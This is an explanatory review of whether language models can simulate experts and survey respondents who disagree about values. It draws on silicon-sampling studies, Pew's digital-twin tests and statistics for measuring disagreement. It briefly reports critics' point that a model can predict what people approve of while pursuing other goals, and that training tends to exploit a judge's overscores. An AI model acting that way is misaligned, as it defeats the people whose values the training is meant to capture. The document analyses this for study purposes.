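# Can language models stand in for experts who disagree about values?

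## What does it mean to use a language model as a proxy for human values?

A language model serves as a proxy for human values when someone uses its output in place of what people would say or decide. Suppose a company wants to know how ethicists would judge a chatbot's answer about assisted dying. It can convene a panel of ethicists, or it can prompt a model fifty times to answer as an ethicist, with a different background each time, and count the results, which is much cheaper and faster. How much to trust the count depends on how the model comes to produce statements about values and on which part of the ethicists' work it is used for.

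Value elicitation means finding out what people value, by asking them or by other means. Value alignment means training an AI system to act in accordance with those values. A language model can serve as a proxy for people in either step.

### How values get into a model

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word in a text is. This probability is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To generate text, the program picks a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers tune these estimates on an enormous body of human writing.

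A language model learns attitudes as well as grammar from the text it is trained on. Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 a first-person description of a young, white, upper-class conservative man who was a strong Republican, and had it complete a list of four words describing supporters of the Democratic Party. It produced "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". When the description was of an old, poor, white woman who was a strong Democrat, it produced "liberal", "young", "female" and "poor". They concluded that such a model contains many biases rather than one, and that the prompt determines which of them it expresses.

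Training a model to predict text isn't enough to make it a good assistant, so developers add preference training, in which they collect judgments of which of two answers is better and train the model on them. In the classic version, people make these judgments. Developers then train a second model to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other, and they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A gets a slightly higher score. The 40 dissenters make the gap smaller, but the scores don't record who they were or whether the same 40 dissent on other questions. Preference training can also narrow the range of a model's answers, as Shi and Haupt found in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026) when they trained a small model on philosophers'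 survey responses.

A preference between two answers is a weak proxy for a value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Their selection method partly explains the reliance on preferences, since they started from four canonical works, most of them about learning from human feedback, and followed the citations. It does less to explain the missing definitions.

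AI feedback also uses comparisons between responses, but a model makes them instead of people. Anthropic researchers proposed the best-known form, Constitutional AI, in 2022 (Integrity Institute, *Examining Constitutional AI*). People write principles, and the model uses them to critique and revise its own responses during training. According to Fortune (2026), this reduces the reliance on human feedback but doesn't end it. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Its model, Claude, uses this constitution to generate training conversations, answers that fit the document, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In this part of training, people contribute their judgment mainly by writing the constitution, which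 the model then applies to many cases.

### Four roles, two of which replace people

Using a language model to find out what people value can mean several different things. For example, a developer might want to know what moral philosophers think about eating meat so that a chatbot can discuss the subject sensibly.

As an interviewer, the model asks real philosophers questions and follows up on their replies. It can steer them with a badly framed question, as a human interviewer can, but every view on record comes from a philosopher. As a summariser, it condenses what 200 philosophers said into a page. The views are still theirs, but the summary may leave out a position that six of them hold, and a reader of the page would have no way to notice.

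As a respondent, the model answers for the philosophers without anyone consulting them. As a judge, it applies values itself. For example, the developer shows it two draft answers about meat, and it picks the better one or scores each. Developers use model judges in training, where this is called AI feedback, and to evaluate finished systems. So many of the papers Smart and colleagues read used models as stand-ins for humans that they added a question to their annotation scheme about whether anyone had consulted actual people.

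A language model replaces people when it acts as a respondent or judge, but not when it interviews real people or summarises their answers. In the Delphi method, a long-established procedure for pooling expert opinion, specialists give estimates independently, then revise them after a mediator sends back an anonymous summary of the group's answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a version in which language models fill every role, so the mediator summarises only other models' answers, and no human takes part after someone has specified the problem. Its panels estimate quantities for risk models rather than state values, but the same design would work for values.

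A respondent's mistakes are also easier to catch than a judge's. A respondent's answer is a claim about what particular people think, so surveying those people can show that it is wrong. A judge's verdict usually doesn't represent anyone in particular, and it can be used as a score or a training signal without anyone comparing it with what a person would have chosen.

### How a silicon sample is made

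Most research on models as respondents uses persona prompts, which tell a model whom to answer as. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sample" for the set of survey answers a model produces under many such prompts. When the persona is a specialist, the respondent is a simulated expert. The method began with public opinion surveys. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) notes that it has since spread to fields including psychological experiments, market research and philosophical reasoning.

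Shi and Haupt, of Adobe and Stanford University, published the template they used for philosophers, which makes the procedure easy to follow. The example below shortens and adapts that template and describes an invented person.

1. The researcher turns a profile into a persona prompt:

> You are a philosopher at a university in Canada. You took your PhD in the United States in 2004. You specialise in normative ethics and have an interest in the philosophy of biology.

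2. The researcher adds a survey question with its permitted answers: "Capital punishment: permissible or impermissible?" For each position the model can accept, lean toward, lean against or reject, and it has to reply with items from the list and nothing else.

3. The model returns an answer, say "Lean toward: impermissible".

4. The researcher codes the answer as a number. Accept counts as +2, lean toward as +1, agnostic as 0, lean against as −1 and reject as −2. Adding 2 and dividing by 4 puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Where a question has two opposed answers, Shi and Haupt express every response in terms of the positive one. Leaning toward "impermissible" is therefore leaning against "permissible", which gives −1, and then 0.25.

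5. The researcher repeats this for every profile and every question. The result is a table with one row per simulated expert and one column per question, which anyone can lay beside the same table for real people.

Once the answers are numbers, their variance measures how much the simulated experts disagree. The variance is 0 if they all give the same answer and 0.25, the maximum on this scale, if half answer 0 and half answer 1.

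Two choices in this procedure affect how much disagreement it measures. First, some questions offer three or more positions that do not fit on a single scale. For their analysis of disagreement, Shi and Haupt kept one position per question, the one on which answers varied most. Second, they always took the model's most probable answer, to remove chance from the results. Suppose that, for a given persona, the model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "impermissible" and 40 percent to "permissible". Random draws over a hundred identical personas would split about 60 to 40, but taking the most probable answer gives "impermissible" all hundred times. Any disagreement in the table therefore has to come from differences between the profiles.

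Argyle and colleagues also explain why they use profiles of real people. The share of a population that gives answer V is the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(V | B) × P(B), where P(V | B) is the probability that someone with that background gives the answer and P(B) is the share of the population with that background. A model on its own gets P(B) wrong because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the population. Silicon sampling corrects this by taking the backgrounds from an actual survey. The model still has to supply P(V | B), so the method depends on the model getting that term right.

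The persona text can matter a lot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. It also cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence on the accuracy of silicon samples. Argyle and colleagues made their claim about groups, and never claimed that their method could reproduce a particular individual. Their term for success, algorithmic fidelity, refers to how closely a sample reproduces the patterns in real people's answers.

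### Why experts, and why their disagreement

AI developers already seek out specialists on alignment questions, such as what a chatbot should do when moral theories conflict and whether a system like it could have interests of its own. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on a news site for the philosophy profession, includes four philosophers at Anthropic and others at Google DeepMind. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and expects to consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the purpose was to help refine the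 constitution. Some critics call the hiring of philosophers "ethics-washing", according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*. Even if they are right about the motive, the questions still need answers, and it is still tempting to ask a model that is always available.

The specialists, however, disagree. The best evidence is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online in October and November of that year. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Of the 100 questions, 40 went to everyone, and each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents, plus anyone who volunteered to answer more. The survey probably understates how far philosophers worldwide differ, because it covers people who work or publish in English, about 80 percent of the respondents placed themselves in the analytic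 tradition, and no question came from a non-Western tradition.

Even so, respondents were widely split. On right action, 37 percent accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 percent toward deontology, which starts from duties, and 31 percent toward consequentialism, which starts from outcomes. (Respondents could endorse more than one.) On food, 48 percent thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances, 27 percent would permit animal products but no meat, and 18 percent would permit neither. On whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39 percent said yes, 27 percent said no, and the rest were undecided or gave another answer. A developer who writes principles for a chatbot faces all three questions.

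The survey gives little reason to expect that more discussion would settle these disagreements. Among philosophers who had also taken part in 2009, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points over eleven years, though shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. And 70 percent of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, so most of them do not regard disagreement as proof that someone has reasoned badly.

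Expert judgment is also an imperfect target. Shi and Haupt consider philosophers arguably the people best equipped to judge alignment questions, but they also cite research showing that professional philosophers remain subject to cognitive biases. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that giving a model an expert's stated criteria and reasoning often helped less than expected, perhaps because experts rely on knowledge they cannot easily put into words. This raises doubts about persona prompts, since an expert's PhD year and specialties may predict her verdicts less well than her own account of her reasoning does.

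A proxy used to elicit values should reproduce the disagreement among experts. If it gave every philosopher the most popular view on food, it would match 48 percent of them but include no vegetarians. Shi and Haupt found a milder form of this problem when they gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them the survey's questions. Every model's answers varied less than the philosophers' own.

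## Why replace people with a model, and how well has it worked for public opinion?

The simplest reason to use a proxy, even one that understates disagreement, is that surveying people is expensive. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, and pollsters' costs rise as fewer people respond. A silicon sample of the same size costs far less, and a researcher can reword a question and run it again the same day. Mother Jones reports that Qualtrics, an established survey company, and newer firms such as Synthetic Users offer simulated respondents for market research.

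Experts are harder to reach than the general public because they are few and busy. Most of those invited to the PhilPapers Survey did not complete it. Preference training makes the shortage worse, because developers need judgments on far more pairs of answers than a panel of ethicists could read.

A proxy can also save money without replacing the human survey. Argyle and colleagues suggested that researchers try out hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for a human one. If the silicon sample misleads them, the human survey will show it.

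Surveys of people can also collect answers from bots. Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth, built AI bots that got past the tools researchers use to detect non-human respondents. He later told Mother Jones that at least 4 percent of the responses in an experiment on a major survey platform came from non-humans. A researcher who buys a cheap online sample may therefore get some simulated respondents anyway, without knowing which they are. Westwood thinks surveys from respected organisations are probably still free of them.

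### Have models already learned human values?

A more ambitious argument is that models have learned human values well enough to judge by them. Early writers on AI risk worried that nobody could write down what people value in a form a machine could use. Any short rule, such as "make people happy", seemed to permit outcomes that people would hate. In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had gone a long way toward solving this problem. If someone describes a situation to the model and asks whether the outcome is good, its answer will usually be close to an ordinary person's. If that is right, developers have a usable substitute for human judgment. They can have a model score possible actions and train another system on the scores, which is roughly how AI feedback works.

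Critics, including some of the writers Barnett was discussing, replied that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. They see getting it to act on those values as the hard part. A system can accurately predict what people would approve of and still pursue something else.

This reply matters a great deal for value alignment, but it is a weaker objection to using models as proxies. Barnett's claim was about whether developers can get a good statement of human values out of a model, and a model can supply one regardless of its own goals. Using that statement as a training target is riskier, because training tends to find answers that the judge scores too highly.

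Barnett's argument has a different weakness on questions where people disagree. "What an ordinary person would say" is clear when the question is whether a robot should knock over a child to fetch coffee faster. But when philosophers are divided, as they are on whether eating meat is permissible, a single verdict from a model represents only some of them. To represent them all, the model must have learned who holds each view and how many hold it. Researchers have tested whether models can represent a divided group mostly on the American public, for which there is plenty of human data to compare with the models' answers.

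### Early successes

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria that a model should meet before researchers use it in place of human respondents:

- People can't tell its answers from human ones. (They call this a "Social Science Turing Test".)
- Someone who reads the answers can infer key facts about the persona, such as its party.
- The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
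- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

They set no numerical pass mark for any of these. Instead, they asked for repeated evidence from different datasets, measures and groups.

One of their tests compared GPT-3's four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans with lists that real people had written. They hired 2,873 people to evaluate 7,675 lists without telling them which came from the model. The evaluators judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be written by humans. That is a good result for a model from 2020, though four words give an evaluator little to judge by. The evaluators also saw lists one at a time, so GPT-3's lists could have passed as human even if it had given every conservative persona the same plausible one.

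Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 predict how participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had voted between 2012 and 2020. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the predictions matched the participants' votes 90 percent of the time. That accuracy is less surprising if a persona prompt includes someone's party, since most strong Republicans vote Republican. Argyle and colleagues limited their conclusion to American politics.

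In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave the model much more information. They interviewed 1,052 people at length about their lives and views, then had a model use each person's transcript to answer survey questions as that person. People don't always repeat their own answers when they retake a survey, so the researchers divided the model's agreement with each person by that person's agreement with their own earlier answers. For example, if someone repeats 80 percent of her answers and the model matches 68 percent of them, the model's score is 68/80, or 85 percent. The simulated people's average score was also 85 percent.

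### Good averages, too little variety

Political scientists at Vanderbilt University prompted ChatGPT to adopt different personas and compared its answers with those of real Americans (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*). The simulated answers varied far less than those in the American National Election Studies (summarised by Verasight). Bisbee told Mother Jones that such data can give an accurate picture of what Democrats and Republicans think on average, but not of the full range of their views. The same prompt also gave different results over a period of three months (also summarised by Verasight). This is a serious problem for anyone checking a published result, since the company that runs the model can change it in the meantime.

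Bisbee and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT, so a defender of proxies could reasonably expect better results from a stronger model and improved persona prompts. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried both changes.

### Pew's test

In September 2026, Pew published a comparison of simulated and real survey respondents. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

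Pew used three surveys that its panel of randomly selected US adults had answered in January, March and April 2026. For each respondent, it created a "digital twin", a persona prompt based on that person's data. There were 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each profile included the person's age, race, education, party, income, county, religious attendance and recent votes. Pew added 71 items from a survey the person took in 2025, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether greater use of AI is good for society. It then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 comment on each profile from the perspective of a social scientist, to bring out what was only implicit in the raw data.

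Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then took the survey as each twin. It answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt so it could stay consistent. The twin answered in Spanish if the real person had, and saw the options in the same order. Pew ran the March and April simulations right after the real surveys ended, so that the two sets of answers came from about the same time.

The simulated percentages were wrong by an average of 12 points. A random sample of 1,000 real people would usually come within about 3 points of the truth on any one answer. Some of the errors were much larger. In the simulated survey, 98 percent of Americans said China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42 percent in reality. All of the twins said China's influence in the world had been growing, compared with 62 percent of real people, and 88 percent said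 the same of India, compared with 30 percent of real people.

Many minority views disappeared. Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened among the real respondents. The twins also underrepresented some experiences. While 13 percent of Americans have visited ten or more foreign countries, only 1 percent of the twins had.

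The twins also expressed less doubt than real people. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that on opinion questions with a "not sure" option, real people chose it 16 percent of the time and twins 4 percent. Pew had told the model that a realistic respondent might not know about some topics or get facts wrong. Even so, 98 percent of the twins correctly answered that the First Amendment protects freedom of the press, compared with 52 percent of real adults. Too much knowledge might be a smaller problem when the persona is an expert, but too little doubt would still be a problem, because many philosophers are undecided on questions such as whether AI systems will be conscious.

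### Errors within groups

The twins imitated Democrats' opinions of Donald Trump much better than Republicans'. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), are the percentages who approved of his performance as president.

| | Real, January | Twins, January | Real, April | Twins, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 46 | 34 | 46 |
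| Democrats and leaners | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Republicans and leaners | 72 | 88 | 69 | 88 |

Trump's approval among Republicans had fallen since he took office, and the twins didn't reflect this. Pew's previous survey on the question, in October 2025, put his approval among all adults at 40 percent. Using that number as the January estimate would have given an error of 3 points, compared with 9 for the twins.

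The same thing happened with US military strikes on Iran, which 67 percent of real Republicans and 93 percent of their twins approved of. The twins got the majority view right, but they left out most of the Republicans who disagreed with their party. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups more generally. There were exceptions. For example, 67 percent of real Republicans but only 35 percent of their twins found it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work, so the simulated parties were closer together than the real ones.

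These errors weaken the argument that proxies give access to people who are hard to reach. If few people from a group answer surveys or write online, a model has less to learn from, and researchers have little human data to check it against. According to Verasight, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that simulated respondents represent majority groups, especially white people, much better than others. The Cornell researcher Angelina Wang told Mother Jones that models portray marginalised groups as outsiders see them.

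### Changing the model changes the public

Pew also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 in place of Opus 4.6. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives an average error of 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus. The two models did well on almost entirely different questions, and Pew found no topic on which one was reliably better. Their answers on when abortion should be legal show how much the choice of model can matter:

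| | Real adults | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| Legal in most cases | 37 | 49 | 32 |
| Illegal in most cases | 28 | 37 | 49 |
| Illegal in all cases | 11 | 0 | 4 |

Averaged over the four answers, Opus is off by 10.5 points and GPT-5.1 by 10. But the Opus sample has a clear majority in favour of legal abortion, as the real public does, while the GPT-5.1 sample has a narrow majority against. The average error doesn't show this difference, or that the Opus sample includes no one who would ban abortion in all cases, a view held by about one American in nine.

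GPT-5.1 tended to give answers at the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", while Opus tended to give answers in the middle. As a result, 88 percent of Trump's 2024 voters in the GPT-5.1 sample approved of him very strongly, compared with 46 percent in the Opus sample. The real figure was 65 percent. A researcher who used only GPT-5.1 would have concluded that nearly all his voters were devoted to him, and one who used only Opus would have concluded that half of them had reservations.

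### How far Pew's results generalise

Pew has a stake in the outcome, because its business is asking people questions. Its policy is that real people, not machines, answer its surveys (Deane 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Its method was nonetheless fairly generous to the models. Pew gave the twins much more information than most persona prompts contain, and had used the January survey to test different configurations.

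Pew probably made the models look worse by simulating individual respondents instead of asking directly what percentage of Americans would give each answer. It acknowledges that direct estimates are generally more accurate, but it wanted a full set of answers for every respondent so that it could see where the simulation went wrong. Someone who only needs a rough national percentage might therefore get an error smaller than 12 points.

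Most of the questions were about politics, all of the respondents were American, and Pew compared only two models, both on a setting that limits how much they reason before answering. Pew says that newer models could make smaller errors. Verasight, which also sells surveys of real people, has since tried a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Five weeks before the 2026 election, it used the model to predict 14 US Senate races, with 1,000 personas per state. Verasight reports a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points in the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. The personas predicted 9 of the 14 winners correctly, compared with 10 for the polls.

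The gap is fairly small, and 14 races are thin evidence, especially because both methods overestimated Republican support in nearly every race. Without that shared bias, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points. The test is still valuable because the model made its predictions before the results existed. Verasight points out that in most earlier tests, the model could have read the right answers during training.

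### Why some studies are so much more favourable

One possible explanation is that Park and colleagues had more information about each person. A long interview, unlike a list of demographic facts, can reveal why someone holds a view and which exceptions she makes. But more information doesn't always help. Pew's profiles were detailed, and its errors were still large. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 real adults. Adding voter turnout and a question about attitudes didn't reliably improve accuracy, and neither did switching to GPT-5. What people say in their own words may be more useful than extra survey variables, but we can't tell from these studies, because they also differ in their questions and measures of success.

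The need for better information also weakens the argument that simulating people saves money. Park and colleagues had to interview 1,052 people before they could simulate any of them, and Pew's twins relied on surveys that real people had already taken. Running Opus also cost enough that Pew used only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in its January survey. This approach saves money when researchers want to ask the same people many more questions later, but they still have to find those people and talk to them first.

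Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly and the press reports the results, so a model may be repeating numbers it has read. Pew's results complicate this explanation. Its twins got Trump's approval badly wrong, and on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier years, their average error was 12 points, the same as on the surveys as a whole. Evidently, a model can be inaccurate even on questions that have been polled before. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* found failures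 on both political and non-political questions.

The studies also measure success differently, and a silicon sample can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose 67 of 100 Republicans approve of the strikes on Iran, but all 100 of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation matches 67 of the 100 individuals. If real people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time, its score on Park and colleagues' measure is 67/80, or 84 percent. Yet its estimate of support is 33 points too high, and it contains no disagreement. A sample can therefore score around 85 percent even if it has lost all minority opinions. Park and colleagues' sample may have kept them, but finding out would require a different measure.

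Even the way researchers collect answers can affect the result. Pew took one answer from each twin and found exaggerated differences between groups. Verasight recorded the probability that each persona would vote a certain way, and its groups differed less than real ones. This may be because a single answer hides the model's uncertainty, for example when researchers always take the most probable one.

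A developer who wants to simulate philosophers faces most of these difficulties. Chatbots often raise new questions, and a persona prompt built from a CV contains much less information about someone than a long interview does. The developer also needs to know about minority positions, which simulations of the public often missed. But philosophers publish their arguments, so a model may have been trained on far more text about their views than about those of a typical survey respondent.

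## What would count as representing disagreeing experts faithfully?

A simulated panel of experts can resemble the real one in some ways and not in others. A developer who wants to check 100 simulated philosophers against 100 real ones can compare:

1. the average answer to each question
2. the spread of answers around that average
3. small minorities, meaning whether a view that only a few people hold appears at all
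4. the joint structure, meaning which positions the same people hold together
5. individuals, meaning whether each simulated philosopher answers as her real counterpart does
6. the reasons people give for their answers

A simulation can pass any one of these checks and fail the next.

### Where each check falls short

If 50 philosophers accept a claim (coded as 1) and 50 reject it (coded as 0), the average answer is 0.5. A hundred simulated philosophers who are all agnostic (0.5) have the same average. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they had models simulate an unpublished experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models followed the differences between conditions fairly well, but on how much people bought, none of them came closer to the spread of human answers than a crude baseline that ignored the conditions.

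A simulation can also get the spread of answers nearly right and still omit a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction misplaces only a tenth of the answers but leaves out one position entirely. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, distinguish excluding a view in this way from weakening its influence. Exclusion can be especially harmful among experts, because the few who reject a popular theory may be the ones who know what is wrong with it. But a missing view isn't always an error in the model. If 1 percent of a profession holds a view, a random panel of 100 real members has a 37 percent chance of including no one who holds it.

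Next, suppose the developer shuffles the names on the real panel's 100 sets of answers. Every statistic about the panel as a whole stays correct, but on an evenly divided question only about half of the philosophers are still matched with the answer they gave. The same can happen to groups. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large second group choose an answer. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right. Such errors wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the profession divides, but they would mislead anyone asking whether ethicists disagree with philosophers of mind.

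Even a perfect set of answers leaves out the experts' reasons. Two philosophers may both think it is wrong to eat meat, one because animals suffer and the other because farming harms the climate. Their survey answers match, but they would probably disagree about a farm whose animals feel no pain. A model that has learned only their answers has no basis for predicting that disagreement. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models imitate organisations' decisions, measured the decision process separately from the result. In one domain, it reports similar accuracy for models that differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's process.

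### Two panels with identical poll results

The joint structure is the easiest thing to overlook, because it doesn't show up in any single question. Suppose a developer asks 100 experts about two claims:

- Some future AI systems will be conscious.
- People should take the interests of any conscious being into account.

She is considering a rule that developers must take the interests of such future systems into account, and an expert supports the rule only if he accepts both claims. Here are two panels she might get:

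| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both claims | 50 | 25 |
| Accept only the first | 0 | 25 |
| Accept only the second | 0 | 25 |
| Accept neither | 50 | 25 |
| Total accepting the first claim | 50 | 50 |
| Total accepting the second claim | 50 | 50 |

In the first panel, the same 50 people accept both claims. In the second, experts who accept one claim are no more or less likely to accept the other. A poll on each claim would show 50 percent support in both panels, but support for the rule is 50 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second. In a third panel, where the 50 who accept the first claim all reject the second, nobody would support the rule.

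More generally, when each claim has 50 percent support, the share who accept both is 0.25 + 0.25r, where r is the correlation between the answers and runs from −1 to 1. If a simulation makes r too high, it exaggerates support for any rule that needs both claims and understates how many people accept at least one. The exaggeration grows with the number of claims a rule needs. A rule that needs three claims, each with 50 percent support, has 50 percent support if the same people accept all three, but 12.5 percent if the answers are independent.

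A simulation can be better at matching the results for single questions but worse at matching how people's answers combine. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained models on answers to social surveys. In one test, on teachers from countries outside the training data, a model that learned each question separately matched the single-question results slightly better than a model that also saw each person's earlier answers. But its combinations of answers were much further from the teachers' own, because it treated linked answers as independent.

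Persona prompts tend to cause the opposite error. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated three American surveys with three models. The simulated answers on unrelated issues were between 1.6 and 4.6 times as correlated as real people's answers. Adjusting the simulated answers to match the human totals for every question still left the correlations on one survey at about 1.5 times the human level in one case and 2.4 times in another.

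The way researchers ask the questions also matters. If a simulated expert answers each question without seeing her earlier answers, only her persona can link her answers to one another. Showing her the earlier answers adds another link, but the order in which she answers may then affect the result. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examines this problem by filling in the same answers in two different orders.

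### Measuring the spread

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is one person's answer, x̄ is the mean and n is the number of people. Very different panels can have the same variance. Suppose that 60 of 100 philosophers are agnostic about a claim, 20 accept it and 20 reject it. In a second panel nobody is agnostic: 40 lean toward the claim, 40 lean against it, 10 accept it and 10 reject it. On the 0-to-1 scale from the PhilPapers example, both panels have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1.

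Shannon entropy measures how evenly people are distributed over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share who give answer x. It is 0 bits if everyone agrees, 1 bit if two answers are equally common, and about 2.3 bits if five are. The two panels above have entropies of 1.37 and 1.72 bits, so entropy does separate them. But it depends only on the sizes of the camps, not on what they believe. If 90 philosophers accept a claim and 10 reject it, a simulation with 10 accepting and 90 rejecting has exactly the right entropy.

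To catch that mistake, researchers compare the two distributions answer by answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does this by comparing both with their midpoint. If P is the human distribution and Q the simulated one, the midpoint is M = ½(P + Q), and

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly M predicts answers drawn from P. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 if the distributions are identical, 1 if they have no answer in common, and 0.53 for the reversed 90–10 panel. Using the midpoint keeps JS finite, whereas KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite if the simulation omits an answer that some person gave.

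JS can be small even when a minority disappears. It is only 0.06 in Wu and Bodhwani's example with the missing 10 percent, so they recommend checking rare answers separately. JS also ignores the order of the answers. If every philosopher leans toward a claim and every simulated philosopher accepts it, JS is 1, the same as if every simulated philosopher rejected it. For ordered answers, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

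All of these measures can come out right for the wrong reason, because random answers also create variety. Suppose that each of 100 simulated philosophers accepts a claim with a probability of 50 percent. One run will look like an evenly divided profession, but in the next run about half of them will have changed their minds. Bang and colleagues therefore measure reliability, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people:

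reliability = variance of people's average answers / total variance

Reliability is 0 in this example. It would be 1 if 50 philosophers always accepted the claim and 50 always rejected it, even though the variance of a single run is the same in both cases. Real people change some of their answers, so the right target is the human level of reliability, not 1. Stable answers aren't enough either. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had models predict how security specialists would answer surveys and found that consistent results across runs didn't imply a close match with the specialists.

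### Measuring how answers go together

The correlation between two questions is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the same person's answers to both. It is 1 in the first panel on AI consciousness and 0 in the second. A correlation matrix is a table of these values for every pair of questions, and a survey with 100 questions has 4,950 pairs. Researchers make one matrix for the real people and one for the simulated ones, then compare the two.

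Researchers can compare the real and simulated correlations in several ways, which may give different results. Suppose three pairs of questions have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among real experts, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the simulation. Correlating the two lists gives a perfect 1, because the simulation has the pairs in the right order and proportion. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is 0.43, because every simulated correlation is three times the real one. Shi and Haupt also use the RV coefficient, an overall similarity score from 0 to 1, and the Mantel test, which shuffles one matrix many times to estimate how often chance alone produces as close a match. With thousands of pairs, even a faint resemblance can pass the Mantel test.

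Shi and Haupt use Jensen-Shannon divergence here too, but apply it to the correlations instead of the answers. They sort the human correlations into 20 bins by size, do the same for the simulated ones, and compare the two histograms. This shows whether a model makes strong correlations too common, but not whether they are between the right questions, since a simulation that correlated the wrong pairs could have an identical histogram.

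Principal component analysis summarises the whole correlation matrix. It finds the combination of questions on which people differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Component k explains a share λₖ / Σλ of the variance, where the λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix, one for each component. For two questions with a positive correlation r, the shares are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. In the first panel on AI consciousness, one component explains all the variance, because each expert's view on one claim determines her view on the other. In the second panel, two components explain half each.

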